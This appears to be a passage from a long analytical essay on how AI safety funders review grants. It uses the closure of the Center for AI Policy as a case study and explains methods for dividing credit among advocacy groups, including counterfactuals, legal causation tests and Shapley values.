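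Sempere also wrote a longer version of his review that assessed each grantee by name, but kept it private because people might find a public verdict unfair or stressful, and others might then treat them badly. His judgements were speculative, and a mistaken one could do lasting harm to an individual. This is a strong argument for protecting someone with a $20,000 research grant, but a much weaker one for protecting an organisation that receives millions and employs a press officer. He shared the private version with some of the fund's members, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. The public version contained the totals, the two sample assessments and a few general observations.

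Coefficient Giving's staff most often cite limited staff time as the reason for not reviewing past grants more. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post, one of its grantmakers estimated that a new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, a month spent studying old grants would delay about $2.5 million in new ones. The funder has also been making grants faster. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

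Faster approval makes later review more valuable, because staff have less time to catch mistakes beforehand. Coefficient Giving is short of staff rather than money, so it could pay outsiders to do most of the reviewing. Spending 0.1% of a $1 billion annual budget would provide $1 million a year, which should cover several studies of important policy grants. Staff would still need to share documents and answer questions, but that takes much less time than running the studies.

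Other funders face different constraints on reviewing their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, brings in temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two, according to a commenter on the recruiting post who has sometimes been one. The people who made the predictions may therefore have left the fund by the time results are known. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, so a review of its record would have to examine both its advice and what donors would have funded without it. EA Funds, the home of the Long-Term Future Fund, may find reviews easier in future with the new full-time team for its AI grants that it announced in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026).

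The recruiting post also contains the clearest statement that Coefficient Giving reviews grants in private. It says that staff have learned over more than a decade from watching the impact of their grants and from information that grantees share only with funders. Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 also indicates that staff were still tracking their forecasts about grants. These statements are good evidence that some kind of review takes place, but outsiders can't judge from them whether staff look for rival explanations or notice when a grantee's success would have happened anyway.

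When funders keep their reviews private, other funders also have to repeat the work. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the original poster mentioned having specific information that made some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees look less promising. Another commenter suggested that sharing it with the fund would be very useful. A third wanted Open Philanthropy to reflect publicly on its 2017 grant to OpenAI, which they thought looked terrible in hindsight. Grantees also have an interest in openness. Staff of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, have publicly criticised AI policy funders, and a published review would give both sides more evidence.

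The last reason is that these funders expect to fail often. Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. It conceded in its post on AI governance that it might never fund anything as valuable as the work behind the Nunn-Lugar Act. Under this approach, one failed grant is only weak evidence that the decision to fund it was unsound.

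Even a run of failures can be hard to interpret. If each grant has a 10 percent chance of a major success, a funder that makes 20 independent grants has a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of no major successes. If each grant has a 5 percent chance, this rises to 36 percent (0.95²⁰). Twenty failures are therefore about three times as likely at the lower success rate, which is useful evidence but far from decisive. A funder that takes large risks needs to review many grants together and look at interim outcomes, which are more frequent than major victories.

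Some AI policy grants might also change policy but do harm. Open Philanthropy called this "sign uncertainty" and gave an example with two $1 million grants. The first has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, for an expected value of 40 units. The second has the same chance of 100 units of benefit but also a 20 percent chance of 100 units of harm, for an expected value of 20. Suppose both the benefit and the harm would come from a law the grantee helped to pass. The second grant would lead to a law 60 percent of the time and the first 40 percent, so a funder that counted laws would favour the worse grant. To avoid this, the funder would have to write down before the vote which versions of a bill it would welcome and which it would regret.

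## The Center for AI Policy and the evidence for its influence

The Center for AI Policy was an advocacy group in Washington that pressed Congress to pass binding AI safety laws. It closed in 2025 when its funding ran out. Two of its staff wrote at length about what it had done and why funders had turned it down, so outsiders can examine a funding decision that would normally stay private.

### Aims, budget and closure

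In its launch announcement, the Center for AI Policy argued that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years to avoid a catastrophe, and that its proposed regulation would help them build the capacity to do this. It told policymakers openly that it was worried about human extinction. Its first funding came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors.

The group's main proposal was a model bill under which private auditors would examine the most advanced AI systems. A small new federal office could block the release of any system whose audit it found inadequate. Staff also promoted more modest measures, such as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

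By early 2025 the group had ten staff and needed about $1.6 million a year, mostly for salaries and health insurance. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but in 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half. In May it had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, appealed to readers of online forums as a last resort. One reader gave $10,000, but the group had stopped operating by June.

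### Sorting the group's claims

Tristan Williams, a researcher at the group, described its record in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025). He wrote that "we don't really know" whether the work had any impact. He thought the group had been building relationships that would have mattered at a later critical moment.

| What staff report | Kind of claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
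| More than 406 meetings with congressional staff | Output | Calendars and emails |
| Eight briefings, reaching over 150 staffers | Output | Attendance lists |
| Public endorsements of about a dozen bills | Output | The endorsements themselves |
| Three offices quoted the group in press releases | Interim outcome | The press releases |
| Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills | Interim outcome | Successive drafts, which are not public |
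| A congressman's letter echoed the group's survey | Interim outcome, if the survey influenced him | The two texts |

The table has no row for a change in the law because staff do not report one.

The number of meetings is most useful for checking other claims. Green-Lowe wrote that the group met about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. Its 406 meetings over two years average about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 members' offices. Meetings probably became more frequent as the team grew, but even 100 a quarter would have left out most offices. The claim can be true only if a small number of people handle AI policy for the whole of Congress.

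The quotations in press releases are weak interim outcomes, because listing a supporter takes an office almost no effort. Williams points to research finding that bills with more endorsements attract more co-sponsors, which improves their chances. Some of that pattern must arise because popular bills attract both endorsements and co-sponsors. The group was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill on the risk of AI-designed bioweapons. This shows that it took up a neglected bill, but not that its endorsement helped the bill.

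The letter came from Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman whom the group had endorsed. He asked AI companies' chief executives about their voluntary security commitments. Williams says the letter's language echoed the group's questionnaire for candidates, but he doesn't quote any distinctive shared phrase, and a congressman could have picked up the general vocabulary of AI safety in many places.

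Williams also credits the group, along with others, with improving press coverage of AI safety organisations. Journalists had portrayed them as naive or as fronts for billionaires, but later treated them as defenders of the public interest. Testing this claim would require classifying a sample of articles from before and after, and accounting for other developments in AI over those two years.

### How an evaluator could test the accepted edits

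The three edits are the group's strongest claims to influence. According to Williams, they included giving a safety office more power, protecting the financial independence of safety officials and assigning new authority to agencies able to use it well. None of the bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an exceptionally unproductive Congress. He withheld the offices' names because revealing them would breach Washington norms. Outsiders cannot check the claims without the names, dates and wording that a good outcome statement contains.

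No evaluator appears to have tested them. The following example shows how a test might work and is not a finding about the group.

The evaluator would begin with the draft bill from before the group commented, the email containing the group's proposed text, and the next draft. If the group's wording appears in the later draft and in no earlier document from anyone else, that is nearly conclusive evidence that the group supplied the text. If the group can't produce the email, its claim is doubtful, since people who send edits to a congressional office nearly always keep a copy. The claim would be weaker still if a draft from before the email already contained the same provision.

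The evaluator would also need to consider other reasons why the text changed:

| Rival explanation | Evidence that would point to it | Whom to interview |
|---|---|---|
| The office had already decided on the change | Notes or a draft from before the group's email | The aide who managed the bill |
| Another group asked for it too | A similar request with an earlier date | Lobbyists for other AI safety groups |
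| Congress's drafting lawyers or a federal agency suggested it | Their written comments on the bill | The drafting lawyer and agency staff |
| The office accepted it as a courtesy, expecting the bill to fail | The provision disappeared when negotiations became serious | Committee counsel and co-sponsors' staff |

The last explanation is easy to overlook. An aide who wants to stay on good terms with a group can accept its edits with little consequence if the bill isn't going to pass. A provision that stayed in a bill despite opposition is much better evidence of influence than one that nobody read, so an evaluator could ask whether the office defended the provision when anyone objected, and whether technology companies' lobbyists noticed it at all.

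The group's own lobbyists could explain which meetings led to each edit, but they have an interest in claiming credit. The congressional aides are better witnesses now than in 2024 because the group no longer exists, so they have less reason to flatter it and less to lose by talking. However, some will have left Congress and forgotten the details.

Staff also claim that the edits made the bills meaningfully safer, which is a separate question from who wrote them. An evaluator could give a few specialists both versions of each bill, without saying which came first, and ask which they would prefer as law. Because the bills died, even a proven edit has not yet changed policy, but it might if a later Congress reuses the text, so the evaluator should search newer bills for the same wording.

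### Why funders said no

Green-Lowe listed eight funders and individual donors that the group had unsuccessfully asked for money in 2025, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund. A Manifund staff member replied that his organisation, which was also on the list, had not previously spoken with the group. Green-Lowe published several of the refusals.

Open Philanthropy's assessment was the most informative. Its staff respected the group's policy ideas and thought its lobbying record was better than they had first believed. They still doubted its political skills, and they concluded that its counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for groups of its type. The Center was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may lobby much more freely than an ordinary charity. Money for such groups is scarce because gifts to them are not tax-deductible and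 many foundations cannot fund them.

Longview wrote that it had found more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the Center for AI Policy before, but some of its recommenders now thought other organisations had done more to bring about policy changes that would not have happened otherwise. They did not name the changes. The Long-Term Future Fund had sent a standard refusal the year before.

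People who knew the funders gave Williams a less flattering explanation, blaming the group's shortcomings more than any general dislike of advocacy. He came to give those shortcomings more weight than he had at first. The group had hired too quickly, putting people in roles that didn't suit them and leaving gaps in technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. Williams wrote that he would not blame a funder for counting this against the group.

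One of the two was Thomas Larsen, the founding chief executive. In one comment, Green-Lowe wrote that Larsen had lost interest mostly for private reasons, and that funders had relied far too heavily on his departure. Elsewhere, Green-Lowe gave a fuller account, saying that Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that the group was powerful enough to succeed in the time available. If the fuller account is right, Larsen's doubts were relevant evidence for funders, though still only one person's opinion.

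Funders also worry that advocacy can backfire. A clumsy group could make AI safety a partisan issue, help pass a flawed law that Congress then leaves in place for decades, or take up time that policymakers would have given to a better group. Williams accepts the first two dangers, and the Center for AI Policy tried to limit the first by building relationships with both parties. He is less persuaded by the third, because a staffer who becomes interested in AI may agree to more meetings on it. He thinks some extra caution is justified but that funders have been too cautious. They still fund some advocacy, however. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a guide whose author was influenced by Williams's post, reports that Open Philanthropy made large grants to another such group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

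The emphasis on counterfactual impact puzzled Green-Lowe. One major donor had told him that it estimated how much good a group's favoured laws would do, then asked how close they had come to passing. He replied that his group's laws were less likely to pass than others but would do much more good. That could be a sound argument, but it leaves out how much the group changed the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group raises the chance of passing a sweeping law, worth 100 units, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The group has contributed 0.1 units. Another group that raises the chance of a modest law, worth 5 units, from 40 to 45 percent contributes 0.25. If the first group had raised its law's chance to 1 percent, it would have contributed 0.9. Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, so the donor's verdict and Green-Lowe's reply both depend on guesses.

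### Green-Lowe's case for scoring rubrics

In a series of posts in May and June 2025, Green-Lowe argued that AI safety funders choose governance grants by informal and subjective judgment. He wrote that without written standards, grantmakers can drift towards projects that appeal to them personally, and applicants can't tell what they are supposed to achieve. He said he still did not know how many edited bills, press mentions or meetings Open Philanthropy would have expected for about $2 million. If he had known in 2023, he said, he might have refocused the group's work or declined the job.

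He proposed that funders publish a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Some points would depend on things anyone could count, such as meetings or laws per dollar. For matters of quality, the funder would describe in advance what earns each point. Grantmakers could overrule the total, but they would have to write down why.

The model came from his earlier work refereeing grants for homelessness services. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and everyone could see the results. He estimated that rubrics would cost a large funder about half a percent of its grant budget.

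Green-Lowe's evidence that AI safety funders lack such a system is fairly good, though it varies by funder. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that of course it had no formalised criteria, and doubted that any functional fund did. Managers there give each application a single score from −5 to +5, with a threshold of 2.9 when Green-Lowe wrote, but they have no set factors for deciding it. Open Philanthropy did have written criteria, which it applied "holistically", but it published no weights or scores. Longview says it attaches quantitative predictions to the grants it recommends, but Green-Lowe could not find out whether it does so for those it rejects.

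He also sent his final post to the five largest institutional funders a week before publishing it. Several people corrected details, but he thought none of the corrections affected his main point. This gives his point some support, since a funder with a detailed rubric could easily have rebutted it. But a week is a short time to respond, and a funder may prefer not to argue publicly with a rejected applicant.

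Green-Lowe's explanation for the funders' choices is weaker. Using online biographies, he counted 19 academic-style researchers and 5 experts in political advocacy on the funders' AI safety teams, and suggested that researchers prefer to fund research. He split each borderline case equally between the two groups. If he had counted them all as advocates, the ratio would have fallen from almost four to one to about two to one. Neither ratio can show that a grantmaker's background caused any particular refusal.

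He had a strong personal interest in this argument. His organisation had just closed for lack of money from the funders he was criticising, and he said he would return full-time if someone paid for it. In one discussion he suggested measuring meetings with politicians, well-attended events, favourable press mentions, endorsements quoted in press releases and edits to bills, all of which his group could already point to. His argument may still be right, and he was open about his position, but a funder adopting his rubric should ask someone else to choose the measures.

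### What a rubric would reward

One grantmaker objected that explicit targets would invite abuse. If funders gave points for congressional meetings, advocates could arrange hundreds of useless ones with junior staff. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Green-Lowe answered that funders could add points for the quality of meetings, and keep adding factors until the total reasonably approximated what they wanted. He noted that restaurant inspectors use checklists, and that the easiest way for a restaurant to pass is to clean the kitchen.

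The comparison makes rubrics look better suited to advocacy than they are, because a clean kitchen or an apartment for someone who was homeless is very close to the intended result, while a meeting with a staffer is far from a safer law. Suppose a rubric gave one point for every 50 meetings and five for each accepted edit. The Center would score about 23 for work on bills that all died. Group A, from the invented example, held a dozen briefings and got its definition into an enacted law, but it would score about 5. A funder could fix this case by giving more points for enacted text, but the rubric still wouldn't measure whether another group would have supplied the same text anyway. A judge would have to estimate that.

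The Center's own staff disagree about which kind of work funders favour. Williams complains that funders already favour organisations with immediate, concrete outputs over ambitious advocacy whose effects are slow and diffuse. Green-Lowe wants more of the score to depend on what can be counted. A badly designed rubric could easily worsen the problem Williams describes.

Green-Lowe also did not show that foundations with rubrics choose better grants. His examples establish that scoring is common, and federal law required it in homelessness services. In principle, a funder could run a simple test by having two colleagues score the same applications with and without a rubric and checking whether the rubric brought their judgments closer together. Agreement would not prove that they were right, but wide disagreement would suggest that the result depended on who read the application.

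Green-Lowe's most reasonable complaint is that nobody told him what success would look like. An easier remedy would have been a page of dated predictions, like Group A's January record, which would have given both sides something more specific to argue about in 2025.

### Replies from commenters and funders

The most pointed reply to Green-Lowe's appeal came from a commenter who warned of adverse selection. The commenter argued that when every major funder has turned down an organisation, there is often a good reason, and funders have little incentive to make it public. An outsider who donates may therefore know less than the funders who refused. The commenter invited funders to say if this was wrong in the Center's case, and none appears to have done so. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted a funder's judgment if anyone had told him whom the group had offended or why its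 proposals were unrealistic, but that he had been told only the funders' conclusion.

Another commenter found the group's accomplishments hard to verify. Green-Lowe said that no donor had raised this before, and that he would gladly have taken any of them to a meeting. He had also sent that commenter a 15-page estimate of how much the group's work had reduced the risk of catastrophe. A collaborator called the group one of the best at its work in Washington, and recalled a congressional staffer describing one of its demonstrations as "terrifying". The remark shows that the demonstration made an impression, but not that the staffer acted on it.

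In a third exchange, Green-Lowe softened his earlier claim that funders could learn very little from results in AI governance because the final outcome is either a catastrophe or no catastrophe. A commenter objected that the progress of an advocacy campaign can be assessed in much more detail. Green-Lowe agreed that he had spoken too loosely, but said that such assessment takes more deliberate effort than counting malaria cases and that the methods are less developed.

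In a reply about rubrics and staffing, a commenter familiar with the Long-Term Future Fund said that very few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers. Most will give perhaps ten hours a week, so recruiting each one takes a lot of resources for the work they do. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do the job, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The shortage helps explain why refusals are brief, but it is a weaker reason for having no scoring system, since a rubric might save time by discouraging unsuitable applications.

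Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, described its decision process in *lukeprog's quick takes*, though not in response to Green-Lowe. He wrote that staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and never decided by majority vote. He also said that his team had searched for years for right-of-centre policy groups and found only a few above its bar, although millions of dollars were available. His account fits Green-Lowe's picture of a process that relies on individual judgment, and it suggests that the team was turning down groups for reasons other than a lack of money.

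### What the public record supports

It is reasonable to believe that the Center was active, had access to congressional offices, and persuaded some of them to take its suggestions. Staff would have taken a serious risk by inventing accepted edits, since several aides could have denied them. The record doesn't show that those edits would not have been made without the group, or that its work made any law more likely to pass. It also doesn't show that the group had no effect, because the group closed after two years and was preparing for an opportunity that might have taken much longer to arrive.

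The refusals add less evidence than the same number of independent judgments would. Some donors told Green-Lowe that they had heard from third parties that the group was not a good use of money, and one recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington said. If several funders consulted the same few people, their refusals partly reflect one opinion. That opinion may have been well informed, since people in Washington can learn of a group's reputation among congressional aides, which outsiders can't see.

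Funders could also have been right to refuse the Center even if every claim in its record is true. They were choosing between it and other organisations, and the public has no comparable account of what those organisations achieved per dollar. However, outsiders can fairly criticise Open Philanthropy's explanation. It told the Center, which was about to close, that the group's counterfactual impact was too low, but didn't say how it had estimated that impact or which of the group's claims it had believed.

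## Dividing credit when several groups push for the same result

Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy partly because it judged the group's counterfactual impact too low. Asking what would have happened without a group is a good way to assess that group, but not to divide credit among several, because their separate effects often don't add up to what they achieved together.

### Three groups, and a total of zero or three

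Suppose the amendment will pass if any two of Groups A, B and C press the committee chair for it, and all three do. Call the value of the amendment 1. Groups B and C would have been enough without Group A, so Group A's counterfactual effect is 0, and the same is true of each of the others. Their effects add up to 0, although the amendment would not have passed without them. The outcome is overdetermined, meaning it would have happened even if any one of its causes had been missing.

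Now suppose the chair will act only if all three groups press. If any one of them doesn't, the amendment fails, so each has an effect of 1 and the total is 3. If each group has a different funder, and each funder reports that its grant won a law, anyone who adds up the reports will be double counting, with a total of three laws instead of one.

Defenders of the counterfactual reply that the mistake is to add the groups' effects together. What would have been lost without Group A and what would have been lost without any of the three groups are separate questions, and the answer to both is one amendment. The same problem can arise within a single organisation. If Group A's report, its March briefing and its April redraft were all indispensable, the amendment would have failed without any one of them, but Group A still helped to win only one amendment.

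The defence is sound, so a funder can keep using the counterfactual to judge a single grant. But it doesn't help a foundation that funded all three groups work out how much each grant contributed to the result.

### How courts and philosophers treat redundant causes

Courts faced this problem long before foundations did, and they usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the standard difficulty with this test, in which two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the test, neither fire was a cause, which judges have found absurd. Courts hold the person behind each fire liable. They also impose liability when any two of three factors would have been enough, as with Groups A, B and C.

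Mackie's INUS condition, which Mayne borrowed for his idea of a contributory cause, was one attempt to explain such verdicts. To apply it, an evaluator lists every combination of factors that would be enough for the result, leaving out anything superfluous. If any two groups suffice, the list is:

(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

Group A is an INUS condition because it is a necessary part of "A and B", which is enough for the amendment but is not the only combination that is. The same is true of the other two groups. If the chair requires all three groups, "A and B and C" is the only sufficient combination, and each group is a necessary condition. Mackie counted this as a limiting case of an INUS condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains.

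The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a similar test in 1985, the "necessary element of a sufficient set" or NESS test. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he built on Mackie and on the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, who had a largely identical test. Under Wright's test, something is a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. Group A counts as a cause whether the chair requires two groups or three.

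Wright also required that the set be sufficient by a causal law, not just a regular pattern. Mackie discussed factory hooters in Manchester that regularly sound at five o'clock, just before workers in London go home, but don't cause them to leave. Similarly, when an advocacy group endorses bills only once their passage is certain, its endorsements are regularly followed by new laws but don't cause them to pass.

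These tests can also distinguish an actual cause from something that would have produced the same result in its absence. If one fire burns down a house and a second arrives when nothing is left to burn, only the first was a cause. Similarly, if the committee used one draft while Group C held an equally good one in reserve, only the draft the committee used was a cause.

However, the tests give only a yes or a no. Group A gets the same "yes" whether it was one of two groups the chair required or one of ten, and whether it ran a two-year campaign or sent one letter. The tests are also designed for combinations that guarantee a result, while a lobbying campaign usually only improves the odds.

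Courts sometimes treat causation as a matter of degree. When they divide liability among several wrongdoers, they may consider how strongly each one's actions contributed to the harm and how much each was at fault, but they do this by judgment rather than calculation. They are least consistent about small causes. If one attacker inflicts a mortal wound and another a minor one at the same moment, courts hold the first liable for the death but disagree about whether the second is also liable. A small group that joins a campaign already strong enough to win is in a similar position to the second attacker.

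### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to calculate how much credit each participant should get. If the groups joined a campaign one at a time, each could be credited with whatever it added when it joined. That credit would depend on the order in which they joined, so it is averaged over every possible order. This average is the group's Shapley value.

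Three groups can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Who completes the campaign if any two suffice | Who completes it if all three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | C |
| A, C, B | C | B |
| B, A, C | A | C |
| B, C, A | C | A |
| C, A, B | A | B |
| C, B, A | B | A |

In both cases, each group completes the campaign in two of the six orders, so each gets one third of the credit. The shares add up to 1, whereas the simple counterfactuals added up to 0 in one case and 3 in the other.

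The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of group i and n is the number of groups. S is any set of the other groups, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of groups in it. The sum runs over all such sets. v(S) is what the groups in S would achieve by themselves, so the second bracket is what group i adds to them. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly those groups come before i. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. If any two of the three groups suffice, Group A adds 1 when it joins B alone or C alone, and nothing otherwise. For each of those two sets, the first bracket is 1! × 1! ÷ 3!, or one sixth, so A's share is again one third.

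*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) lists four properties of this formula. The shares add up to the total, actors who contribute equally get equal shares, and an actor who never adds anything gets nothing. If a result comes in two steps, an actor's share of the whole is the sum of its shares in each step. Sempere also describes this last property as indifference to the order in which actors join. No other rule has all four properties, so anyone who rejects a Shapley result has to give up at least one of them.

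### Two groups of unequal strength

The formula is more useful when the groups differ. Take a separate case, with only Groups A and B and with invented odds:

| Who campaigns | Chance of passage |
|---|---|
| Neither group | 0.1 |
| Group A only | 0.3 |
| Group B only | 0.2 |
| Both groups | 0.6 |

Together the groups raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.6, a gain of 0.5. Without Group A the chance would have been 0.2, so Group A's counterfactual effect is 0.4. Without Group B it would have been 0.3, so Group B's effect is 0.3. Group A alone adds 0.2 and Group B alone adds 0.1, so the remaining 0.2 of the gain arises only when both campaign. Both counterfactual effects include all of that 0.2, so they add up to 0.7, more than the two groups achieved together.

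Two groups can join in two orders. Group A adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, an average of 0.3. Group B adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, an average of 0.2. These shares add up to 0.5, the groups' combined effect. Each group gets credit for what it would have achieved alone, plus half of the additional 0.2 that results when both take part.

When groups duplicate each other's work, their counterfactual effects instead add up to less than the joint gain. If either group alone would have raised the chance from 0.1 to 0.5, and both together raise it to 0.6, each has a counterfactual effect of only 0.1. The joint gain is still 0.5, and each group's Shapley share is 0.25.

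These are shares of a change in the probability that the amendment passes. If it does pass, it would be wrong to say that Group A was responsible for 30 percent of the result. Neither group gets credit for the 0.1 chance that the amendment would have passed without them.

### The case effective altruists make for it

Effective altruists, who look for the ways of giving that do the most good, took up the Shapley value because they often compare charities by cost per result. Sempere sets out the main arguments in a post and admits there to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship".

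One example concerns two donors, Alice and Bob, who would do better by coordinating. Each has $1,000. A large project needs both gifts and would do 15 units of good, while two smaller projects need one gift each and would do 10 units apiece. If both donors choose the large project, each can claim a counterfactual effect of 15, because the project would have failed if either had not given. If they fund the smaller projects, each can claim only 10, but the total good rises from 15 to 20. Donors who want the largest counterfactual claim will therefore choose the worse outcome. They would choose the better one if they compared Shapley shares, which are 7.5 each for the large project and 10 each for the small ones. Advocacy groups could make the mistake of chasing counterfactual claims if every group wanted to be indispensable to one famous bill.

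When each group claims full credit, cost estimates can also be too low. Suppose that saving a life takes four organisations, each of which is indispensable and spends $5,000. Each can truthfully report that it saved a life for $5,000, but saving another would cost $20,000. A funder who compared the $5,000 figure with that of a charity working alone would be badly misled. Sempere points out that an organisation that switches to Shapley values will look worse than competitors that don't.

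Sempere also objects to strategic waiting. Alice could wait until Bob has paid for half of the large project, then treat his money as given and claim all 15 units. Averaging credit over every order in which the two could contribute removes the reward for going last.

Alice and Bob could solve some of this without a formula by talking to each other, and the counterfactual effect of Alice proposing the better plan is 5 units. The Shapley value is more helpful when many organisations can't easily agree on a plan, or when someone has to report afterwards what each achieved.

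### Chances that nobody can observe

The simple counterfactual for Group A requires one estimate of something that never happened, while the Shapley value requires an estimate for every possible combination of groups, or eight estimates for three groups and 1,024 for ten. Sempere discusses this mainly as a problem of computing time, for which good approximations exist. In advocacy, the main difficulty is lack of information, because only one combination of groups ever campaigns, and even for that one, an evaluator sees only whether the law passed, not how likely it was to pass.

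The division of credit can be very sensitive to the guesses. In the uneven case, if the chance with Group B alone were 0.4 instead of 0.2, with the other figures unchanged, the two shares would be reversed: Group A's would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 and Group B's would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Few evaluators could confidently tell a 20 percent chance from a 40 percent chance in a legislature that never faced that situation.

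People who favour Shapley values can reply that ignoring the other combinations is also a guess, and usually a worse one. An evaluator who credits Group A with the whole amendment has in effect assumed that Group B would have achieved nothing alone. Sometimes there is evidence to draw on, such as an earlier session in which only one of the groups campaigned. An evaluator could reasonably calculate the shares for a range of figures and report only what holds across the range. If Group A comes out ahead under every plausible set of odds, the foundation can rely on that ranking, even though it can't trust the exact shares.

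### Who counts as an actor

The shares also depend on whom the evaluator lists. Suppose all three groups are needed, and each gets one third. Suppose also that Group C, a coalition of unions, has four members, all of them needed. If the evaluator lists the unions separately, there are six actors, and Group A's share drops to one sixth even though its work hasn't changed. The evaluator might also add the senator who sponsored the amendment, the newspaper, and the engineer whose dismissal it reported.

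A funder that paid out money according to Shapley shares would reward organisations for splitting up. If Group A split into a research group and a briefing group, both necessary, there would be four actors, and the two new groups would together get half of the credit instead of a third.

Sempere acknowledges the problem and illustrates it with an invented example. A government spends $60 million on vaccinating people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead another 500,000 people to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one actor, the charity is credited with 250,000 people, at 40 cents each. If the government counts as ten indispensable agencies, the charity is credited with about 45,000, at $2.20 each, more than five times as much. The charity still looks far cheaper than the government, which spends about $18 per person credited to it when counted as one actor and $17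 when counted as ten. An evaluator can likewise try several lists of actors and check whether the ranking stays the same.

A better defence is to choose the list according to its purpose. A foundation comparing its three grantees can list those three and treat the newspaper and the senator as part of the circumstances. The resulting shares are usable only as a division of credit among the grantees. It would be a mistake to compare Group A's third with another foundation's figure based on a list of twelve.

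### Why shared credit is a poor guide to the next donation

A foundation choosing its next grant needs to know what its money will change, and a formula for dividing credit can steer it to the wrong choice. Suppose it can pay for a popular campaign worth 40 units, which another funder will certainly cover if it doesn't, or a neglected one worth 15, which nobody else will fund. Either funder could have paid for the popular campaign, so the formula gives each of them 20 units of credit for it. If the foundation chooses the popular campaign because 20 is more than 15, the neglected one goes unfunded and the total is 40. If it chooses the neglected campaign, both are funded and the total is 55. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised this kind of objection in 1984 against judging acts by a person's share of the total benefit.

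Supporters can answer that this calculation was too narrow because it covered one campaign at a time, rather than what the two funders could achieve with all of their money. Each could achieve 40 alone. If the foundation funds the neglected campaign, the two achieve 55 together, and the foundation's share is the average of 40 and 15, or 27.5. That is more than 20, so the wider calculation leads to the right grant. But the evaluator had to know that the other funder would step in, and anyone who knows that can identify the right grant with an ordinary counterfactual.

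Earlier commitments cause a similar problem. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the large project and can't get it back. Alice can now complete it and create 15 units, or fund a small project and create 10. If she still credits herself with only half of the large project's units, 7.5, she will choose the small one and waste Bob's gift. The usual reply is that Alice should treat Bob's gift as fixed and calculate as if she were the only actor. Her Shapley value then equals her counterfactual impact, which is the full 15 units, so she completes the large project.

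That reply seems right for a single decision, but foundations work with the same partners year after year. If a large funder always treated its partners' commitments as settled, they would learn to commit early to their favourite projects and leave the funder to fill the gaps. The funder therefore has to consider how its choices will affect what others do next time. A good counterfactual estimate includes those reactions, though many estimates omit them.

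### Several funders behind one grantee

Suppose Group A can't run its campaign for less than $200,000, and two foundations each pay half. The campaign raises the amendment's chance of passage by 10 percentage points. Each foundation can claim all 10 points, and so can Group A, for a total of 30. If all three split the credit equally, each gets about 3.3 points. If the foundations take Group A as given and split the credit only between themselves, each gets 5. Both divisions are consistent, but a foundation's 5 points overlap with a grantee's 10, so adding them would count some credit twice.

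One donor's gift often changes what another gives. GiveWell compares this to buying wedding presents. If a friend buys the couple a toaster, you will probably spend your money on something else, so the friend has displaced your gift. If other guests have bought six of the twelve place settings on the couple's list, you may decide to complete the set, so they have drawn in your money. A grant to Group A could likewise draw in money from other donors by making the issue more prominent.

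Sempere gives an example in which a charity displaces government spending on bednets. The charity spends $1 million on nets. Without the charity, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, but it instead spends that money on something half as valuable. Together they do as much good as $1.25 million spent on nets. The charity's counterfactual effect is $750,000 and the department's is $250,000, so $250,000 of the total is credited to neither. Their Shapley shares, $875,000 for the charity and $375,000 for the department, add up to the full $1.25 million.

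The formula can also credit funders who spend nothing. Suppose three foundations were each willing to pay Group A's whole budget, and one did. If the other two had no better use for their money, Group A gets three quarters of the credit and each foundation gets one twelfth, including the two that paid nothing. If only one foundation had been willing, it and Group A would each have received half. It makes sense for a lone funder to get more credit than an easily replaced one. It is harder to accept that the foundation that paid gets the same share as those that were only willing to, and this is a reason not to use these figures to measure generosity or effort.

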